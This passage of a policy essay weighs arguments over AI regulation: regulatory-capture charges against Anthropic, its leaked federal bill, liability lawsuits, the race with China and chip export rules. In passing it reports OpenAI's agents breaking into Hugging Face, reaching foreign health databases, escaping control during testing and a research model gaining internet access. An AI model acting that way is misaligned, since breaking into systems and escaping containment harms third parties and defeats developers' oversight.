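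In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) agree with Andreessen that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they think about 11 million workers in declining occupations (the range is 6 million to 16 million) may have to find a different kind of work. Only one in seven could move with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while most of the growth is in the best-paid two-fifths. About 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

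Call-centre workers already find such moves difficult. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

When a worker asks a technology executive whether AI will take her job, a forecast of total employment does not answer her question. It also does not settle what governments should do. Amodei proposes wage insurance, which compensates people who have to accept a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If unemployment became large and permanent, he would add long-term income support. Governments can adopt wage insurance without accepting his forecast. If Andreessen is right that displaced workers will soon find better-paid work,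 few will claim it and the programme will cost little.

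## The claim that those who warn have selfish motives

Amodei warns about jobs and catastrophe, but his company, Anthropic, sells AI, so his opponents often ask what he gains from the warnings. They accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to govern. Regulatory capture does happen, and Andreessen took his account of it from an economist who had seen it while working in government.

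### Baptists and bootleggers

When Bruce Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected to have to teach the regulators some economics. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew quite a lot. He was more surprised that companies were sometimes afraid he would get rid of expensive rules.

He concluded that companies want protection from competition, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while seeming only to serve the public. He named the theory after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day.

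A rule can protect large companies from smaller rivals even if it applies equally to all of them. Suppose complying with a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if it disliked the paperwork.

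Yandle was explaining who supports a rule and who profits from it. His theory does not imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen claims that the bootleggers tend to win "even when the Baptists are right". His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks are now much larger. But their later growth does not show that the act caused it, and the big banks had lobbied against much of the act.

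Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger" to cover anyone who receives a salary or grant from a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet to "foster AI panic". Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law itself, whereas most researchers get the same salary whether or not a bill passes. By Andreessen's definition, a doctor paid to warn people about smoking would also be a bootlegger.

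His better advice about people who build AI while warning about it is to "watch their actions, not their words", since outsiders can check what those people do.

### Sacks, Huang and the charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quoted a passage in which he called the technology "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quoted Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

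According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had taken the company's side.

Huang made this accusation on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026. According to TechSpot, he said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation and that those who did were "deeply conflicted". He did not name anyone, but TechSpot thought he meant Amodei. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* quoted him asking why these people were talking to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". Gizmodo conceded that regulatory capture was a real risk and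 that companies use talk of danger as marketing, but pointed out that Huang's fortune had grown by nearly $100 billion during the AI boom.

By September, Huang had changed his accusation. On the 10th he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because "the industry is getting ready to launch some products", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which was reason enough to talk about cybersecurity, though some companies may well have had products to sell.

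Later that month he told CBS News that the warnings of doom made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". In the same answer, which Hong quoted, he admitted that he did not know their motives. He did not mention the simplest explanation, that the people giving the warnings believe them. He also said that they were not really asking for more laws but "to be relieved of the laws we do have".

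In January he made almost the reverse accusation, that the same people wanted so much regulation that it would stifle start-ups. Both accusations could still be true of a single federal law, which might impose costs that only large companies could afford while also cancelling state laws those companies disliked. Finding out whether Anthropic wanted such a law requires looking at the bills it supported.

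### The version from the left

Critics who favour strong regulation of business have made a similar charge. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and suggested that the largest companies should be free to coordinate how they did so. In the *American Prospect* article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described this as the beginnings of a cartel. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money so fast that the real reason for wanting a slowdown could be their finances rather than safety.

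The economic argument is plausible. A company that cuts its spending on new models alone may lose customers to a rival that does not. If all the companies cut back together, each saves money without losing customers to the others. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, so Huang was right that Amodei was asking for relief from existing law.

But a race that pushes companies to spend too much can also push them to test too little. An agreement to slow down could help with both problems, so saving money would not show that the safety reason was a pretence. Altman's behaviour fits the financial explanation badly. He said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety", although a company short of cash would normally want to raise money sooner. However, selling shares would also have meant publishing its accounts, which OpenAI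 may have wanted to avoid. Wimbish and Dayen also cite signs that Google was joining the other two in setting up a body to regulate themselves. Google pays for its AI out of large profits, so a shortage of cash cannot explain its part in the plan.

### What a motive can prove

The accusation has the same structure whether it comes from Sacks, Huang or *The American Prospect*:

1. The speaker would gain from the rule that the warning supports.
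2. That gain explains why the speaker gives the warning.
3. Therefore the warning is false.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps. A locksmith who says a customer's lock is broken hopes to sell a new one, but the customer can check whether the lock is broken by trying the door.

The first two steps can still make a warning less informative. How much less depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it anyway:

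odds after = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A speaker with nothing to gain would warn 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it were not. That speaker's warning triples the odds, which raises the probability to 25 per cent. A speaker who profits from alarm might warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not, so their warning raises the probability only to about 14 per cent. If the speaker would warn 90 per cent of the time in both cases, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

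Even a wholly selfish warning should therefore leave the listener's estimate of the danger unchanged. It would lower that estimate only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which is an odd thing to assume about anyone. The listener also has evidence that does not depend on Amodei's honesty, such as what the agents at OpenAI did.

The second step of the accusation is also weaker than it looks in Amodei's case. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was the lead author of a paper on accidents that AI systems might cause. Anthropic's business plan cannot explain a concern he had before the company existed, although it may have given him more reason to keep talking about it.

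### What Anthropic supported

Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, the law at the centre of the dispute with Sacks, counts against the claim that the company wanted to suffocate start-ups, because the law does not weigh heavily on small companies. It requires the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety and security protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies.

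Anthropic was also not "principally responsible" for the law. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had already taken a tougher bill through the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic gave that bill qualified support, and only after asking for amendments.

However, SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic, which later described the law as making compulsory the kind of transparency that responsible laboratories already practised voluntarily. A company that already publishes its safety policy gains when the law makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because a company acting only out of self-interest would also have supported it.

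Anthropic has also taken positions that were less convenient for it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei, in a *New York Times* essay of June 2025, opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Republicans had put into President Trump's main spending bill. The freeze would have spared Anthropic from complying with many different state laws, and opposing it annoyed an administration with power over the company. In 2026 Anthropic supported an AI safety measure in Massachusetts alongside the campaign groups Encode and Secure AI Project, while OpenAI objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The two companies have much the same commercial interest in state rules, so that interest alone cannot explain their disagreement.

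### The draft that Politico published

The best evidence for the critics appeared on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Four months earlier, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Safety advocates thought the draft fell well short of that standard.

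*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the laboratories' models, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

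The draft federal law would also preempt, or override, state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified three weaknesses:

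- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

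Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and Hashim found that they treated those laws in mostly similar ways. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors the best federal framework yet, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Anthropic's draft went further in one respect, since it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim thought its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

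A spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a fuller defence. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprinted it with his objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino wrote that the thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model could be abused, and that states would keep their ordinary liability law. He conceded that the wording on preemption needed revision. Mowshowitz replied that some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

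Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, because a government could use such a power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim agreed that the draft came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, but he thought this was why the draft protected Anthropic more than the public.

The draft is poor evidence for what Sacks and Huang said about start-ups, because cheap audits and a high threshold for blocking models would not stifle anyone. The draft fits Huang's September accusation better, since it would have taken some powers from the states, but he was wrong that companies like Anthropic were not asking for more laws. The draft would also have made outside evaluation compulsory and required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours.

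It also split the coalition that Yandle's theory describes. Encode had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the leaked draft made him "viscerally angry". The Baptists in this case read the text, objected within days and got a promise of changes, although Andreessen had called the Baptists naive and warned that bootleggers use them as cover.

Both groups of critics think that Anthropic acts in its own interest, but they draw opposite conclusions. Huang and Sacks conclude that there should be fewer rules, while Hashim and Mowshowitz want stricter ones that Anthropic has less influence over. Which conclusion is right depends on how dangerous the technology is, and the company's motives cannot settle that. But because of those motives, Congress should not let Anthropic write the law. Amodei seems to agree in principle. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles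 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. The next day, Terry complained in the conservative *National Review* that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

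People outside the AI companies also warn about catastrophe, so the companies' motives matter less than they would otherwise. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is an academic. In October 2026 he urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, which would make it harder for Anthropic to recruit.

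Andreessen is right that some people who warn about AI have interests too. Jacob Coxon, who caused alarm in September 2026 by saying that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", is a former Anthropic researcher, and former employees of technology companies often keep shares in them. Campaign groups need donations, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. But many of these people could earn far more by building AI than by criticising it, so money doesn't convincingly explain their choice of career.

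People who warn about AI without a commercial stake can also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have no AI models to sell either, and they doubt that AI will escape human control. When people without a commercial stake disagree this much, a listener has to compare their arguments.

### The optimists' interests

Yandle's theory also applies to campaigns against regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, extended it to the deregulation of that period and found that the pattern is universal, although which moral arguments succeed depends on the administration. In the campaign against AI rules, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that delay will cause deaths, and the bootleggers are companies that would sell less if AI slowed down. Andreessen may well be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, and so may Amodei in the campaign for rules.

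Nvidia has the most obvious interest, since any rule that made companies train fewer or smaller models could reduce its chip sales. It had also clashed with Anthropic before Huang questioned anyone's motives on the podcast. TechSpot recounted that the two companies argued in May 2025 over limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnant bellies and among live lobsters. Nvidia scoffed at these stories, although Chinese customs had documented such cases. Under export controls, Nvidia loses customers and Anthropic's Chinese rivals lose access to chips, so each company was arguing for the policy that suited it.

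Andreessen Horowitz has invested in developers of AI models, including the French company Mistral and Musk's xAI, as well as in many smaller companies that a badly designed rule would hurt most. Sacks is a venture capitalist too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to large language models, so he gains if investors believe that those models are a dead end. Schmidt's interests are less clear. He founded a drone company and was also among Anthropic's first outside investors in 2021, so he has backed the company that Sacks accused of fear-mongering.

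If these interests proved the optimists wrong, Amodei's interests would prove him wrong too, and AI would have to be both dangerous and safe. The formula for warnings also applies to reassurances. If Huang would say there is no danger whether or not there is one, his saying so leaves the listener's estimate of the probability of danger at 10 per cent.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative. In June 2026 Huang accepted that some government regulation and safety standards were needed, as Boak reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026). He later told Ezra Klein that laboratories unable to contain their experiments would have to shut down. Both measures could reduce Nvidia's sales, so these remarks deserve more weight than his "0% chance" claim. Amodei has similarly said that technology companies should not regulate themselves,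 and he will deserve more credit for it if Anthropic supports a law that makes its own models easier to block.

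## The claims that existing law is enough and that new rules help China

Someone can take AI's dangers seriously and still oppose new laws. In September 2026 Huang told CBS News that concerns about safety were legitimate, but that companies should be held accountable under existing US law. Other opponents of regulation accept that new rules might prevent some harm, but argue that the rules would also let China take the lead in AI. Neither argument depends on the risk of catastrophe being zero, so evidence against Huang's "0%" does not refute them.

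### Huang's case for current law

According to Hong, Huang considers safety mainly a matter for engineers rather than governments. He wanted authorities to hold companies to existing laws before legislators rushed to write new ones for AI. That month, President Trump also said civil and criminal law could deal with AI.

This position has advantages. Laws against fraud and negligence do not have to define AI, so they do not go out of date when the technology changes. Courts mostly consider harm that has already happened, which is easier to judge than a forecast. A company also usually knows more about its own systems than an official writing rules for them in advance.

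State officials have used these laws against OpenAI. Florida sued the company over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the grounds, which include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability (responsibility for harm regardless of fault). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, in separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Congress passed no law on frontier AI in that time.

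### What lawsuits prevent and what they miss

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, compensates victims and gives companies that expect to pay a reason to avoid accidents. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand the risks better than officials do. It works badly when a company could not pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

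A company that cares only about money will adopt a safety measure if

*c* < Δ*p* × *s* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *c* is the cost of the measure, Δ*p* is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, *s* is the chance that victims sue and win, *L* is the harm the accident would do, and *A* is the most the company could pay. The measure is worth adopting for society whenever *c* < Δ*p* × *L*.

Suppose a measure lowers the probability of an accident by one in a thousand. If the accident would do $10 million of damage and the victims would certainly win in court, the measure is worth $10,000 both to the company and to society. But suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, the company could pay only $100 billion, and the victims had an even chance of winning. The measure would then be worth $1 billion to society and only $50 million to the company. If the accident killed everyone,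 the company would pay no damages because nobody could sue.

Insurance normally lets a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover. But Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Four nonprofits quoted this statement in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

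Victims would also have to prove what caused their injuries. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, victims would need to find out which model he used and show that he could not easily have managed without it, though the developer would hold most of the records.

A legislature can act before anyone is harmed by requiring developers to disclose their safety plans, have outsiders test their models, or obtain approval before release. Disclosure is the least burdensome of these, but it relies on someone else to act on the information. Approval gives the most protection, but it delays harmless models, and officials may test for the wrong danger.

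Governments often use both lawsuits and safety rules to control dangerous industries. The United States licenses nuclear reactors and has had a special liability scheme for them since 1957, because private insurers would not cover a major accident. Rules can also make lawsuits more effective, since a victim can prove negligence more easily when a company has broken a safety standard. Huang therefore did not need to choose between current law and new rules, and his support for outside safety audits suggests he saw some value in checks before harm occurs.

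### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. His account is close to Huang's view that such accidents are failures of engineering, so the case is a good test of whether current law can deal with them.

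To win on unfair competition, Bonta has to show that OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. To prove deception, he would need evidence that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were likely to mislead the public. He does not have to find a customer who lost money. For public nuisance, he has to show that OpenAI's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares. OpenAI could answer that its agents broke into one company, not a public resource. Bonta points to other incidents, including access to foreign government databases of health information, and says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

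Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

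Bonta also seeks civil penalties, which California law caps at $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were ten million, the maximum would be $25 billion. A company that cannot predict how a court will count violations will struggle to decide how much to spend on prevention.

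The timing supports both sides of the argument about existing law. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The suit came quickly, within four months of the attack, but a judgment may take years, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times. Californian cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead in 2000, and the case lasted until 2019, when it ended in a $305 million settlement.

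Bonta also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the state is still trying to learn basic facts that it could have had within days under a law requiring full reports of such incidents.

### The attempt to stop five developers

The nonprofits, which sued four days before California did, want much more from existing law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. As Hetzscholdt (2026) explained in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits want a court to forbid these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. They also want the court to ban AI from autonomously doing research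 aimed at more capable AI.

To sue as private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). That may be enough, since the state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

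The nonprofits must then show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and developing artificial general intelligence. Hacking is already a crime, although companies may dispute that they are responsible for an agent's actions. No statute plainly forbids developing general intelligence. The nonprofits also need evidence against each defendant, because an accident at OpenAI does not show that Google was careless.

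Even if the plaintiffs prove all this, the judge would have to accept that stopping a whole line of research is a suitable remedy. Hetzscholdt thinks they have persuasive evidence of safety problems but will find it much harder to justify the order they want. Lawyers had already urged caution about suing to prevent a future catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

The nonprofits rely heavily on the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. These statements may help to show that the companies knew of a risk, but they don't show how large it is. If plaintiffs can use honest warnings to close down a company's research, its lawyers will advise executives to keep quiet. California's suit creates an opposing incentive, since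 Bonta is suing partly over reassurances that he considers false.

Existing law can also punish companies for being cautious. In September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). All four also face a separate lawsuit for refusing to stop. Judges can decide only what current law requires in each case, so legislators must decide how much cooperation on safety the law should allow.

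Lawsuits may still influence companies before any ruling. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida asked a judge to bar it from developing new ones without outside oversight. But OpenAI later said the pause, which ran from 20 September to 1 October, happened because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, so the order of events does not show that Florida's request caused it.

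### The race with China

"Whoever wins AI, WINS," Trump wrote in September, in a post that Hong quoted, adding that he would keep the United States ahead of China. As an argument against safety rules, this depends on three premises:

1. It matters greatly that the United States stays ahead.
2. Safety rules would slow American companies enough to endanger their lead.
3. China would not slow down too.

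How much an American lead over China in AI matters depends on the danger. If the Chinese government could use better AI to break into American power grids, being ahead would help the United States find and repair the weaknesses first. But if the danger is a misaligned system that nobody can control, it makes little difference which country builds it. In that case, the main value of a lead is the time it gives for safety work, and a country loses that benefit if it refuses to use the time that way.

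In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The gap was already short in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came near the performance of a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. So short a gap makes the argument about delay more serious, because even a modest delay could use up much of the American lead.

Whether a rule delays development or only release matters more than the length of the delay, though. Suppose the United States leads by six months and a new law requires a one-month safety review of each model. If companies keep working on the next model during the review, the lead in released products falls once, from six months to five, and stays there. If they have to stop all development during each review and they produce three models a year, they lose three months every year and the lead is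 gone after two years. The argument that new rules help China is therefore much stronger against repeated pauses in development than against tests before release.

Disclosure rules should slow companies even less. California's SB 53 mostly requires practices that Anthropic said responsible laboratories already followed. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was a larger interruption than that law requires, and the company was still among the leaders in November. Rules can also bind foreign competitors. If Congress required tests for every powerful model sold in the United States, a Chinese company would have to pass them to sell there, although it could ignore them elsewhere.

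China already regulates AI, in one respect more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check that their models refuse forbidden ones. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors narrowed the gap with their American rivals while subject to a form of approval that those rivals did not face at home.

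This is evidence against the claim that any rule before release would make the United States lose the race with China, but it is weak evidence about the effect of tougher safety rules. The Chinese government's main aim in regulating AI is to control political content. Its 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident during internal testing like the one at OpenAI. The rules also don't show that China would match an American slowdown.

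China might not do so under an agreement. Chinese leaders would not want to lose control of AI either, and China signed the 2023 summit statement about catastrophic harm. Each country might prefer to slow down if it could be sure that the other was doing the same. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile test. The race argument is strongest against a unilateral halt, and weaker against rules that would take effect only once both countries could check compliance.

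### Nvidia and the chips

The United States has also tried to stay ahead by slowing China, and has restricted exports of advanced chips to it since October 2022. Huang opposed these restrictions while also using the race with China as an argument against regulation. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win, citing its cheap energy and the prospect of 50 sets of state rules in America. Hours later he issued a softer statement that China was "nanoseconds behind".

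Nvidia has given several reasons for wanting to sell to China. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years. He also argued that the United States benefits when Chinese programmers build on American technology, since their software then runs best on American chips. Sales abroad also help pay for Nvidia's research.

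These reasons are consistent with wanting America to win if winning means that the world runs on American chips. They are hard to reconcile with the fear that China will build the most capable models, because Chinese laboratories need chips to do that. The disagreement is partly about time, since export controls can hold China back for a few years but can also strengthen its chip industry over a few decades. Someone who expects the next few years to be decisive should probably support the controls, while Huang's position makes more sense if the competition lasts much longer.

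Chinese companies rented American chips in other countries, which the earlier rules had allowed. This suggests that their own chips were not yet good enough.

The US government acted against these arrangements in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the reason as preventing companies from avoiding existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

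- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, would reach it. Linked data centres count together.
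- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for many American companies operating there.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Huang had already resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November, after press reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). Megaspeed, which runs data centres, is suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The scandal may have affected the timing of the rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had expected some of the changes. The scandal has no bearing on whether Huang was right about export controls.

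Early estimates suggest the rule is expensive. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of work by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, estimates that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. Some of the delayed business may still go ahead, so the figure may overstate what the industry has lost.

The Trump administration accepted that cost and required exporters to get approval before selling chips, rather than holding them liable in court afterward. Prior approval is the strictest of the methods that the administration's allies oppose for AI safety. Once a Chinese laboratory has trained a model on American chips, no lawsuit can undo the training. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that causes irreversible harm, so an official who accepts it for chips needs another reason to reject it for safety.

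### The case for waiting

Officials can count chips, but nobody yet knows how to measure whether a general-purpose model is safe. This is a reason to wait before legislating, because a legislature that acts too early may require the wrong measurement and then find that requirement hard to change.

President Biden's 2023 order shows how this can happen. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that the most capable models would need the most computing power. DeepSeek then came close to matching the leading models with R1, whose underlying model it had trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The European Commission had a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft classified systems by their intended use, which suits software for screening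 job applicants better than a chatbot with many uses. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

An early rule can also entrench the companies that helped to write it. They will design their products around a standard that a newcomer with a safer method might not meet. A licence based on today's tests could keep out the kind of new system that LeCun is trying to build. Even honest experts from large companies would tend to recommend the methods they know.

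David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses depend on it and change is expensive. Opponents of early regulation stress the lack of knowledge and supporters stress the growing expense, but Collingridge considered both problems real.

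Waiting is therefore a good policy if governments will learn a lot in the meantime and can repair any harm that occurs, but a bad one if the harm is irreversible. It works only if someone collects the information governments are waiting for. Bonta is still trying to obtain OpenAI's records months after the attack, and companies have little reason to publish evidence that plaintiffs will use against them. A legislature that wants to know more before it sets safety standards should at least require developers to report their accidents now.

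## How industry arguments reach lawmakers

An argument against regulating AI changes the law only if it reaches someone who can write, block or delay a law. Showing that an official heard the argument is often easy, but showing that it changed what the official did is much harder, and critics of industry influence often skip that step.

### Five routes

The most public route is framing, or presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out. An official who sees AI as a race with China will ask whether a rule slows American companies, while one who sees it as a product safety issue will ask whether the rule prevents accidents. Andreessen's essays and Huang's interviews can frame the issue for officials neither man has met.

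Executives with access to lawmakers can make the same case in private, where critics can't respond. Companies also send formal submissions when a government asks for comments on its plans. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI used a White House consultation to ask for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

The industry does not need to persuade appointees who already share its views, such as Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI at about the same time as Sacks's appointment.

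The last route is money spent on lobbyists, donations and election advertising. It can help sympathetic candidates win, and it can also frighten politicians already in office.

### What would count as evidence

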